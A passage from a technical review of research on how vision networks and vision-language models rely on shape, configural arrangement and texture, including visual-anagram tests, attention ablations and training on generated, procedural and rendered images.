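Kayyam modified the convolutional network to keep only some of its responses active. This version relied more on shape, but the improvement did not carry over to textured pictures of digits and clothes. Kayyam describes it as a proof of principle and recommends other designs, including networks with feedback connections, which send information from later layers back to earlier ones.

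The disagreement is partly about what counts as shape. The accompanying paper, *Position* (2026), argues that apparent shape bias usually comes from local fragments rather than the relations between an object's parts. A network could join short marks into smooth edges without using the relations between those edges, so Lonnqvist's results do not show whether convolutional networks can represent global shape.

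Kayyam also names contour integration, the linking of visual fragments into outlines, as an ability that feedback connections would support. But *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes research at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which networks without feedback learned to do this. They did best after training on gently curved contours, the kind people detect most easily.

Another experiment changed the content of the training images but kept their number and the network design the same. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a trained masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of pictures. They trained two copies of it for 500 more passes, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on the same images converted to texforms, which keep some of the texture and coarse form but scramble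 the object's structure.

The researchers then showed both networks four discs with pieces cut out, arranged so that people see the edges of a square between them. In other versions, these edges curved inwards or outwards. The researchers hid the gaps between the discs and measured how closely the edges each network filled in matched the intended ones. On a score where 1 is a perfect match, the network trained on natural images averaged 0.52 and the one trained on texforms averaged 0.26.

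The texform network also relied less on overall symmetry. When the hidden part of a cross could be filled in with either a straight edge or a fourth arm, the texform network drew the straight edge, while the network trained on natural images favoured the arm. The study had only one training run of each kind and tested filling in gaps, not naming objects, but it does show that whole, coherent objects in the training images affect how a network completes a contour.

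The evidence therefore supports narrower versions of Lonnqvist's and Kayyam's main claims. Changing a network's training images can improve contour integration without changing its design, and which existing design is used seems to matter little. But nobody has shown that adding more photographs alone would close the gap with people, and a comparison of existing designs cannot rule out that a new one would learn contour integration from far fewer images.

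### Outlines and silhouettes in vision-language models

GPT-4o is a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text and answers in words. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 such models on silhouettes. A silhouette keeps the whole outline, so a model does not have to link fragments, but it shows nothing inside that outline. Each model had to give the exact name of the object. The table shows average accuracy for 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

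| Pictures | Categories | Original pictures | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 100 | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| Common objects (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| Objects with intricate outlines | 125 | 39.8% | 26.3% |
| Thin objects, such as combs | 193 | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| Bird species | 200 | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Pokémon characters | 1,160 | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The drop varies a great deal, although Baranwal and colleagues call it a "texture bias cliff" and describe it as universal. Accuracy on thin objects barely changed, perhaps because they have little texture to lose. On the Pokémon characters, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 23% and GPT-4.1 from 79% to 49%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65% to 53%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% both times.

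The test also measures more than reliance on texture, because silhouettes remove other cues, and many bird species have almost the same outline. A model that answers "crow" when the label is "American crow" gets no credit. Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking the pictures to at most 200 pixels may have caused some errors.

They found no improvement on Pokémon silhouettes as open-weight models grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, and concluded that the weakness is architectural. But the best proprietary model scored 53%, compared with 3.1% for the best open-weight one, so the flat trend does not extend to every model. The wrong answers also suggest that training data contributes to the weakness. Of the open-weight models' wrong guesses, 79% were characters from the first generation of games, which make up only 20% of the test but have had the longest time to appear on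 the web.

The results are very different when models only have to choose among everyday categories. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 cue-conflict study, with the original 16 categories as options. People had averaged 71.9%, and 34 of the models scored higher, including GPT-5.5 (76.2%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (78.7%). Many of these leads are within the margin of error for 80 pictures. Even an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 73.8%, though Athreya and Malladi had fitted a new readout to it using the set's other silhouettes.

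Only four of the 34 more accurate models matched the error consistency between people, which was 0.49. All four were recent proprietary models, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.59. There were too few images to rank the models reliably, but most of the others fell below the human value. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had an error consistency of only 0.37, although its accuracy of 83.8% was among the highest.

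*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) converted photographs of animals into sparse black-and-white pieces of contour and asked 11 vision-language models to describe them. The models named between 54% and 88% of the animals, and seven people named 71%. The best models have caught up with people on this test, though the human figure comes from only 35 answers.

That success depended on the kind of fragment. When Pu and colleagues drew the animals with typed characters instead, people recognised 69% of them, while the best model, GPT-4o, recognised 47% and four models recognised none. People also found 80% of animals hidden in the shapes of a larger scene, while no model found more than about 5%. The newer GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o on the pieces of contour (73% against 83%) and recognised only 1% of the animals made of typed characters, although both models named animals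 in ordinary photographs equally well.

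## Recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts

A network that joins broken marks into a contour may not register where on the object that contour lies. Neither integration bias nor shape bias measures whether it does. For example, a cue-conflict image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant has the cat's ears, paws and tail in their usual places. A network that detects only the points of the ears will label this image "cat", which counts as a shape answer, but it would give the same label if the ears were on the cat's back.

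Psychologists use the term "configural processing" for sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. Researchers test for it by rearranging the parts while keeping each one intact.

### Silhouettes with misplaced parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They first filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's best guess matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four. Its five best guesses included the correct shape for seven of the 20 manufactured objects and one of the 20 animals. In later experiments, the networks could not name glass figurines or outline drawings, but they named some plain silhouettes.

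The team altered those silhouettes in two ways to find out what information the networks used. When they disrupted the global shape but preserved local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the contour locally but preserved the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks stopped classifying the pictures correctly. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks used relations between nearby edges but had no access to global shape.

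People depended on arrangement much more here than in Burgert's experiment, where they lost only 3% of their accuracy on photographs shuffled in a 3-by-3 grid. A shuffled photograph still shows an eye or a patch of fur, which may be enough to identify the animal, whereas a silhouette has only its outline.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder again used animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, a study York University announced in 2022. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so a bear's head might face one way and its feet the other. In the data set *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (2022), Baker labels these animals "Frankenstein".

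The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but did not affect the networks. Baker and Elder also modified the networks' training and design to make them more like the brain. None of the modifications produced configural processing, and no network accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that the method has two weaknesses. Flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, and a solid black shape can hide small differences in arrangement. The researchers designed a test that makes two different animals from the same parts.

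### Two animals from the same 16 pieces

Each pair of pictures in the new test is a visual anagram. Sixteen square pieces in a 4-by-4 grid form a wolf, for example, and the same pieces in a different order form an elephant.

An image generator called DeepFloyd IF makes the pairs. Like other diffusion models, it starts with random noise and removes a little at a time. At every step it estimates the noise twice, once with the pieces in their original order and once with them rearranged. One estimate steers the picture towards a wolf and the other steers the rearranged picture towards an elephant. The program returns the rearranged estimate to the original order and adds the two together:

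combined estimate = estimate for the original order + estimate for the new order, put back in the original order

Removing the combined noise makes each picture look more like its animal at the same time. The written descriptions all specify simple black paint on a grey background, so the paint does not indicate the category.

The test has nine categories (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and 72 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

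configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct ÷ all pairs

A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 9 chance on each picture, so its expected score is 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair out of 72. A model that uses the pieces but ignores their order should score zero, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same answer, which cannot be right for both.

Unlike shape bias, the score does not rise when a network merely becomes worse at using texture, but it depends on how well the network recognises painted animals. A network that is right on half of the pictures would score about 25% if its errors on the two pictures in each pair were independent, and zero if it always got exactly one of the two right. Doshi and colleagues found that even low-scoring models could classify single pictures correctly, which suggests that the paint was not the main reason for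 their low scores.

With only 72 pairs, a single pair changes the score by 1.4 points. The team therefore built a larger set of 1,440 pairs and retested every model. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

### Why networks limited to small patches fail

Rearranging the pieces also creates new seams. A network might recognise the elephant by a small contour that appears only where two pieces meet, without using the overall arrangement.

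BagNets, which ignore how a picture's small patches are arranged, provide a check on this. The team tested versions with patches at most 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, while the anagram pieces are 64 pixels wide. A patch inside a piece provides the same evidence in both pictures, but one that crosses a seam could reveal the difference. At the largest size, about three quarters of the patches cross a seam, yet BagNets scored only between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams evidently contain too little information at that scale to tell the pictures apart.

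A network could still rely on somewhat larger cues. Two neighbouring pieces might form a trunk or a pair of ears, which a network could recognise without checking where the legs are. A high score shows that a network combines information over greater distances than BagNets can, but not necessarily across the whole animal.

### Scores by type of model

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows those with published scores that are most useful for comparison.

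| Model | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | ImageNet labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | 142 million images, without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Web images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
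| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Web images with captions | – | 77.8% |

DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models scored highest, and the best of them approached human performance. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then saw a noise mask, and chose one of nine icons.

Accuracy on photographs predicts the score poorly. SigLIP was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary ViT-B/16, but it recognised both animals in 56 of the 72 pairs, while the ViT-B/16 did so in only 17.

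Methods that raise shape bias did little to improve configural shape scores. Training on Stylized-ImageNet greatly increased the shape bias of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but had little or no effect on their scores. Stronger adversarial training also raised shape bias without changing the score. So did passing on only the outputs of the most active units in each layer, a change similar to the one Kayyam made.

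Doshi and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most affected the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images. The network still relied on small, heavily textured fragments rather than the whole object. Restyling evidently had a larger effect on which local details the network used than on the distance across which it combined them.

### Blocking long-range attention

In a transformer, patches exchange information through self-attention, so researchers can block exchanges over chosen distances and see what the model loses. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They left attention unrestricted for the class token, a separate token that collects information from the patches for the final answer.

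In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, and in the other, only to patches farther away. The team applied these limits to one block of the network at a time. A block is one round of attention and the processing that follows it.

Limiting attention to nearby patches sharply reduced the configural shape score and changed the class token, most of all in the middle blocks. Limiting attention to distant patches made little or no difference. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on long-range attention. Its configural score was already low, so it had less room to fall, but its class token also changed less, and that measure isn't limited by a low starting score.

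Doshi and colleagues infer that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient. The evidence that they are necessary is good. The team also disabled long-range attention in every block before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2, and the middle blocks again mattered most. The claim that these interactions are sufficient is harder to justify, because nearby patches could still exchange information in all the blocks the team left unchanged.

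"Long-range" also covers some fairly short distances. Two patches span 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece, so many of the blocked exchanges were within a single piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbours, but it cannot show how much of the animal the model uses.

To trace the change from parts to wholes across each model's layers, the team also compared pictures with the same pieces but different animals, pictures with different pieces but the same animal, and pictures that shared neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar representations. By the final layers, shared pieces no longer mattered, and pictures of the same animal had more similar representations. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had a larger effect than a shared animal through to the final layer.

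### How much training images explain

The two ViT-B/16 models come closest to isolating the effect of training. They share a basic design and have similar ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP scores 54 points higher. SigLIP was trained on different images and many more of them, with captions instead of labels and a different objective, so the training images could account for anywhere from very little to nearly all of the gap.

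Model design can account for a difference about half that size. The ordinary ViT-B/16 starts by adding a learned code for each patch's absolute position. Doshi and colleagues also tested five versions, trained on labelled images, that encode position in other ways, mostly by how far apart patches are.

| How ViT-B/16 encodes position | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute codes | 23.6% |
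| Relative positions | 38.9% |
| Rotary codes, which turn each patch's features by an angle that depends on its position | 51.4% |
| Mixed rotary codes | 48.6% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute codes | 52.8% |

Adding absolute codes to the ordinary rotary version left its score at 51.4%. The position codes may not explain all of these gains, because the networks' training could also have differed in other ways.

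Training on more images was not enough for convolutional networks to score highly. One of the 86 models, a ResNet-50 trained on about a billion images, was not among the highest scorers. The Stylized-ImageNet result is stronger evidence about the effect of image content, because restyling changes how the pictures look but not their number or subjects. Training on restyled pictures barely affected the score, perhaps because a restyled cat still has its parts in the usual places. A network can still recognise the cat from a single part without making errors that would force it to use the others.

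Doshi and colleagues think the training objective matters most. DINOv2 trains a "student" network on small crops of a picture to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives larger crops. To match it, the student has to relate a part, such as a paw, to the rest of the animal. Captions may have a similar effect because they describe the whole picture. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing pixels, which they can often do using nearby detail. This training alone did not produce the change from parts to wholes in the middle layers.

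This explanation is reasonable, but the masked autoencoders were also trained on different images. They learned from ImageNet, while DINOv2 learned from a collection over 100 times as large. A better test would use DINOv2's method to train the same transformer design separately on each collection and compare the scores. Both training runs would show the same total number of images, counting repeats.

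Convolutional networks score poorly, which is consistent with Kayyam's call for new architectures, but the best models use the transformer design that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. Models with this same basic design can score 24% or 78%, so an architecture that connects distant patches does not ensure that a model will learn to use those connections well.

### Noise robustness and shape bias

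Across the 86 models, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. This shape bias is not the usual ratio. Doshi and colleagues corrected it for accuracy:

corrected shape bias = √(shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)) × √(shape answers ÷ all trials)

The correction lowers the score of a network that rarely gives either the shape or the texture answer. A network with 300 shape answers, 700 texture answers and 280 others has an ordinary shape bias of 0.30 and a corrected score of 0.27. One with 30 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 1,180 others has the same ordinary shape bias, but its corrected score is 0.08.

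The configural shape score predicted robustness to noise better than even this corrected measure, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.62. It also better predicted whether a network relied on the object instead of the background (0.76 compared with 0.32).

Shape bias correlates with noise robustness partly because it also correlates with the configural shape score. The three published correlations imply that, among models with equal configural scores, shape bias would correlate with noise robustness at only about 0.23. The configural score would still correlate with noise robustness at about 0.69 among models with equal shape bias.

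None of this shows that attention to arrangement protects a network from noise. Larger training sets and higher general accuracy could improve both attention to arrangement and robustness to noise, and the calculation does not control for either factor. Geirhos and colleagues had also made a ResNet-50 more robust to noise by training it on restyled photographs, which hardly changes the configural score. Networks can therefore become more robust to noise without learning how parts fit together.

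### How high-scoring models keep track of position

A 2026 follow-up from Harvard, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), examined what patches communicate to one another. It compared DINOv2 with a label-trained ViT-B/16 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. At each layer, the researchers split a patch's representation into three parts:

representation = layer average + position part + content part

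The layer average is the same for every patch and every photograph. The position part is the average representation at one place in the grid across all photographs, minus the layer average. The content part is whatever remains, which depends on the photograph. As a check, the researchers tried to work out a patch's location from its content part alone and did no better than chance.

In both networks, most attention depended on what the patches contained. DINOv2 made more use of interactions that combined the content of one patch with the position of another. For instance, such an interaction could let the network process an eye differently depending on where the ear is.

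The networks differed more in how they represented the grid. In DINOv2, the position parts kept their two-dimensional layout through every layer, with neighbouring patches still next to each other. In the ViT-B/16, the layout had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth of its 12 layers. Some positional information remained, but the network no longer represented horizontal and vertical as clearly separate directions.

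The content parts of DINOv2 changed steadily from layer to layer, while those of the label-trained ViT-B/16 stayed similar from early layers to late ones. The researchers suggest that the ViT-B/16 mostly refines its description of an eye, whereas DINOv2 comes to represent the eye as part of a face. They believe this combination of a stable layout and changing content allows a network to process whole shapes.

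Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend this account to high-scoring models in general in the conference abstract *When Models See Wholes*. They report that removing the influence of surrounding patches in the middle blocks makes the configural shape score collapse. This result supports the claim about changing content. The evidence for the role of the stable layout relies more on comparison, and the detailed study compared only two networks, which had different objectives and training images. Disturbing the layout in DINOv2 without changing the content would test that role directly.

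### Global shape and the human brain

A September 2026 study led by Biyu He of New York University is less favourable to the networks. Her team varied shape, texture and internal detail separately, and more than 200 networks did worse than people when only global shape was available (Voss, 2026, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*).

This need not contradict the high anagram scores. A picture with only global shape differs from ordinary photographs in many ways, and a network may fail on it for reasons other than insensitivity to arrangement. An anagram also contains painted detail inside each piece, which a network can use. But most of the models Athreya and Malladi tested named silhouettes more accurately than people did, so results for pictures with only global shape seem to depend on the models and the task. Tests of existing networks cannot rule out that a change in training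 would close the gap, which Voss presents as structural and not fixable.

Networks can also predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's use of global shape. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes the match to texture-like information. It notes that networks that recognise objects more accurately do not reliably predict brain responses better, which is consistent with the levelling-off that Gokce and Schrimpf found.

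Texture synthesis can test this explanation by scrambling a picture so that the texture remains but the object's form disappears. Network features from these scrambled pictures can predict people's EEG recordings as well as features from the originals do. A high brain score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents how an object's parts fit together.

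## Training on generated and rendered images

Photographs from the web differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to change one feature of a training set without changing others. With synthetic images, researchers can choose the object, style, viewpoint or surface, and make as many images as their budget allows.

Many of these images come from text-to-image generators, which turn a prompt such as "a photo of a dragonfly" into a picture. The class named in the prompt serves as the label. A setting called guidance controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Stronger guidance makes objects easier to recognise but the pictures more alike.

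Procedural programs use mathematical rules to draw patterns such as fractals, which repeat similar forms at smaller and smaller scales. These patterns usually contain no recognisable objects. Rendering software calculates how a three-dimensional computer model would look from a given angle, with a given surface and lighting.

### Networks trained only on generated images

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested four networks that other groups had trained on images from generators such as Stable Diffusion, and compared them with nine networks trained on real images. The table includes five of those nine. Its corruption scores are averages over ten types of corruption, five from ImageNet-C and five from a related set in which effects such as fog depend on distance from the camera.

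| Network | Training images | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs | Points lost to a mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 53.0% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 8.5 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 53.6% | 7.9 |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 25.4% | 5.4 |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 1.2 million real | 76.7% | 54.3% | 9.5 |
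| DINOv2 (self-supervised) | 142 million real | 84.5% | 70.9% | 6.0 |
| SynCLR (self-supervised) | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 49.9% | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 45.6% | 5.9 |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 5.3 |

SynCLR's final classifier, like those of the other self-supervised networks, was trained on real ImageNet photographs, which helps explain SynCLR's accuracy on clean photographs.

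All four networks trained on generated images lost a larger share of their accuracy to corruptions than the real-image networks they were meant to match. Singh and colleagues think this is because real photographs already contain some noise, blur and compression, whereas generated ones are clean. Differences in augmentation may also contribute. The ResNet-50 trained on real images scored four points higher on clean photographs than the standard version, which suggests it was trained with a newer method.

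For the background test, researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. The last column shows how much further accuracy fell when that background came from a different class instead of the same one. By this measure, three of the four networks did about as well as those trained on real images. However, it excludes any accuracy lost to the cutting and pasting itself. SynCLIP's accuracy fell 19 points in total from the original photographs to the mismatched backgrounds, and CLIP's fell 16.

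On photographs of objects in unusual settings, such as an airplane in a forest, SynCLR kept more of its accuracy than MoCo v3 or DINOv2, but SynCLIP kept less than CLIP.

### How prompts affect renditions and shape bias

On renditions, Singh and colleagues focused on whether each network's confidence matched its accuracy, and the networks trained on generated images did fairly well. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported accuracy on renditions in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. They trained a ViT-B on ImageNet and on images of the same 1,000 classes that Stable Diffusion generated from several kinds of prompt. Singh's team later measured the shape bias of the networks trained on generated images.

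| Training images | New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 68.8% | 42.2% | 31.2% | – |
| 1 million, class names | 39.1% | 41.0% | 23.0% | 0.39 |
| 1 million, detailed captions | 45.3% | 35.7% | 19.5% | 0.33 |
| 1 million, CLIP's 80 wordings | 40.4% | 52.9% | 33.5% | 0.57 |
| 16 million, class names | 45.6% | 51.8% | 31.4% | 0.56 |
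| 16 million, detailed captions | 54.8% | 51.4% | 30.9% | 0.45 |
| 16 million, CLIP's 80 wordings | 49.3% | 68.8% | 44.3% | 0.69 |

CLIP's developers wrote its 80 wordings as category descriptions for testing it. Several describe a drawing, painting, sketch or cartoon, so the generator produced many renditions. That probably explains why these images were so useful for ImageNet-R. With 1 million images, switching from captions to the 80 wordings raised accuracy on renditions by 17 points. Keeping the captions but using 16 times as many images raised it by 16 points, though models trained on the larger sets also received more training.

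The same switch raised shape bias from 0.33 to 0.57. This suggests that renditions make a network rely more on shape, which the LAION-Natural experiment left open, though the 80 wordings also varied the pictures in other ways. The wordings also made the networks more robust to corruptions. With 16 million images, the network trained with the 80 wordings kept 54% of its accuracy on corrupted pictures, while the one trained with captions kept 44%. Mixing restyled photographs into ImageNet had a similar effect.

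### Is the higher shape bias due to missing texture?

SynCLIP had the highest shape bias in Singh's main comparison, and the ViT-B trained on generated images had a higher shape bias than every label-trained and self-supervised network. SynCLR was about level with MoCo v3. Singh and colleagues infer that generated images contain a wide variety of shapes, but they caution that the images may lack varied texture, in which case a network would favour shape only because it had learned less about texture. Kim's team had shown that shape bias can rise in this way without the network getting any better at recognising shapes.

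Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) support this caution in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They generated 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes with each of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. To isolate structure, they converted the images to depth maps, which record the distance to each point but no surface pattern. To isolate texture, they trained a BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide. Networks trained on generated images came much closer to matching those trained on real images when they used depth maps than small patches. More detailed prompts improved the structure but hardly helped the texture.

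Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then expands, and this process alone causes part of the loss. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor and decoder and trained a network on the results. Its accuracy on real photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but when they kept only fine detail in the pictures, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

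They did not measure shape bias, so the link between poor texture and a high shape bias is an inference. Synthetic images do not always have this effect. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel in an image. On its interior images, networks trained only on synthetic images relied more on texture than those trained on real ones.

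### Scaling up generated images

Fan and colleagues found that the error on real photographs, measured as a loss, fell predictably as they added generated images:

loss ∝ (1 ÷ number of images)^k

A larger k means that each doubling of the training set reduces the loss by a larger proportion. The relation held from 125,000 to 4 million images, but k was smaller for generated images than for real ones, even with the best prompts and guidance. Beyond 4 million images the improvement slowed, partly because the network was too small. A larger network continued the trend to about 8 million. Some classes hardly improved because the generators could not draw them correctly. More than one generator had this problem with "tiger cat" and "vine snake".

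The best prompts for ordinary photographs were captions that another program had written for ImageNet's training pictures. The generated images therefore depended on real photographs, in addition to any used to train the generator.

Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP on LAION captions paired with the original pictures, generated ones, or both. The table shows average accuracy on 15 other classification tests.

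| Captions | Generated pictures | Real pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

CLIP trained on 371 million generated pictures did slightly worse than CLIP trained on 16 million real ones, which scored 49.8%. Combining real and generated pictures helped most when there were few captions. The combined set had two pictures for every caption, so some of the gain may come from having more distinct images.

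Singh's team also tested these CLIP models. The captions were the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the pictures better than the team's main one. At the largest size, the model trained on generated pictures kept 31% of its accuracy under corruption, while the one trained on real pictures kept 52%. The model trained on both also kept 52%, and its shape bias was 0.60, up from 0.52 for real pictures alone. Adding generated pictures to real ones thus raised shape bias without reducing robustness, although 0.08 is a small difference between single models.

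Image generators that make better-looking pictures have not produced better training sets. In Adamkiewicz's experiment with class names as prompts, a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) classified 45.5% of real photographs correctly. One trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025) classified 9.9% correctly, although it recognised 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures. The newer generator's images of each class were evidently too alike. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) also reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion worked better than newer ones, and suggests that the newer versions' images may be less varied.

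In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that developers had sped up by training them to imitate a slower model in a few steps. With images from one of these, FLUX.2-klein, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,281 images per class made little difference, and a ResNet-50 reached only 8.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy rose to 34.2% when they adjusted the generator's first step, which largely determines a picture's layout, to match the slower model without strong guidance. Training on images from the slower model itself gave 37.2%.

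### Mixing real and synthetic images

Fan's mixture had more distinct images than either of its parts, but some later studies held the total number of images fixed. *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) trained networks to spot bubbles in laboratory images, using 2,240 training images each time. Accuracy barely changed when up to a quarter of them were synthetic and was still at least 99.17% at three quarters, but it dropped markedly with no real images.

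*SynGallery* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, recognising individual paintings. With 12,403 training images, replacing all the catalogue photographs with rendered gallery views raised a precision score from 67.2 to 73.5. Unlike the catalogue photographs, the renderings showed each painting from several viewpoints. The best proportion of synthetic images therefore depends on what they add. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) proposes a way to estimate this proportion without training a series of networks on different mixtures.

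Training only on generated images left the networks in Singh's study unusually vulnerable to tiny changes chosen to cause errors. But Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adding generated images to adversarial training substantially improves resistance to such changes.

### What a generator passes on from the web

Stable Diffusion can draw a sketch of a dog because it was trained on LAION, a dataset of web images that includes sketches and dogs. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures therefore learns indirectly from those web images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) cites the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A generator can select and recombine what it learned from LAION, but its pictures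 cannot contain more information about LAION's images than the images themselves do.

Geng and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for five tasks and found that real images worked at least as well as generated ones on every task. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, and the real ones, on the same subjects, were retrieved from the two billion images in its training set. For recognising types of aircraft, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. The conclusion also held for mixtures of real and generated images. The generated images contained blurs and other artefacts, and some of the details that distinguish one class from another were wrong.

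The generator learned from web images and can produce drawings and paintings, but it loses fine texture and rarely reproduces the noise and compression of ordinary web photographs. This fits the results above, in which generated images helped with renditions much more than with corruptions. Because the generated images can include drawings, a high score on sketches does not show that a network can recognise drawings without having learned from any. Training the generator on LAION-Natural, which has almost no renditions, would test how much of the score depends on drawings from the web.

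### Fractals and other procedural patterns

Procedural images avoid this inheritance. Benarous, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Synthetic Datasets*, used six sets of 95,000 images each, none of which required photographs:

- fractals
- four sets from StyleGAN2, an image generator, left untrained and given random weights (one set plain, one with extra fine noise, one imitating the sparse detail of natural images, and one that added edges with consistent directions)
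- pictures from a StyleGAN2 trained on the output of 21,000 small graphics programs

The researchers trained two ResNets and a small transformer on each set, mainly by having them match two crops of the same image. These networks had no object categories, so the usual shape-bias test would not work. Instead, for each cue-conflict image, the researchers found the five others that the network represented most similarly. They checked whether those five indicated the right shape category and, separately, the right texture category. They then put the correct results into the usual shape-bias formula.

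However, this measure differs from the standard one and has its own weakness. The cue-conflict images reuse each object photograph about eight times, so a network might simply match copies of the same outline, as in Tartaglini's test.

To measure generalisation, Benarous and colleagues froze the networks, trained a new final layer on real photographs from the small Tiny ImageNet dataset, and tested them on other photographs from the same dataset. Shape bias did not predict accuracy. Training on images from the plain untrained generator produced the highest shape bias, but accuracy on photographs did not stand out. Those images are very smooth, so the networks may have relied less on texture because there was hardly any to learn from. Singh's team later raised the same possibility about generated pictures. The images based on graphics programs, probably the most varied, gave the best accuracy.

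The researchers also trained networks on between 5% and 100% of several image sets. Shape bias rose with the number of real photographs but hardly changed with the number of synthetic images. Benarous and colleagues propose using this rise to measure how varied a training set is. Their measure would need to be checked against an independent measure of variety, especially since shape bias also differed between network designs and training methods.

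### Rendered objects with substituted textures

Rendering can keep an object's shading while replacing its texture, which is hard to do with a photograph. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, took 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, such as elephant, butterfly and mug. They rendered each model from 12 angles with each of 100 textures from the same categories, producing 120,000 images, so an elephant might have the surface of a butterfly. They also made a second version of each image without the shading and shadows within the object, leaving only a textured silhouette.

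They tested a ViT, a Swin transformer and three versions of ResNet-50, and asked 125 students to name either the shape or the texture.

| Answers | Silhouette only | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People naming the shape | 87% | 92% |
| Networks choosing the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks choosing the texture | 27% | 19% |

Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, no network would have matched people on the silhouettes. The students' advantage of knowing which cue to name therefore cannot explain the gap between them and the networks.

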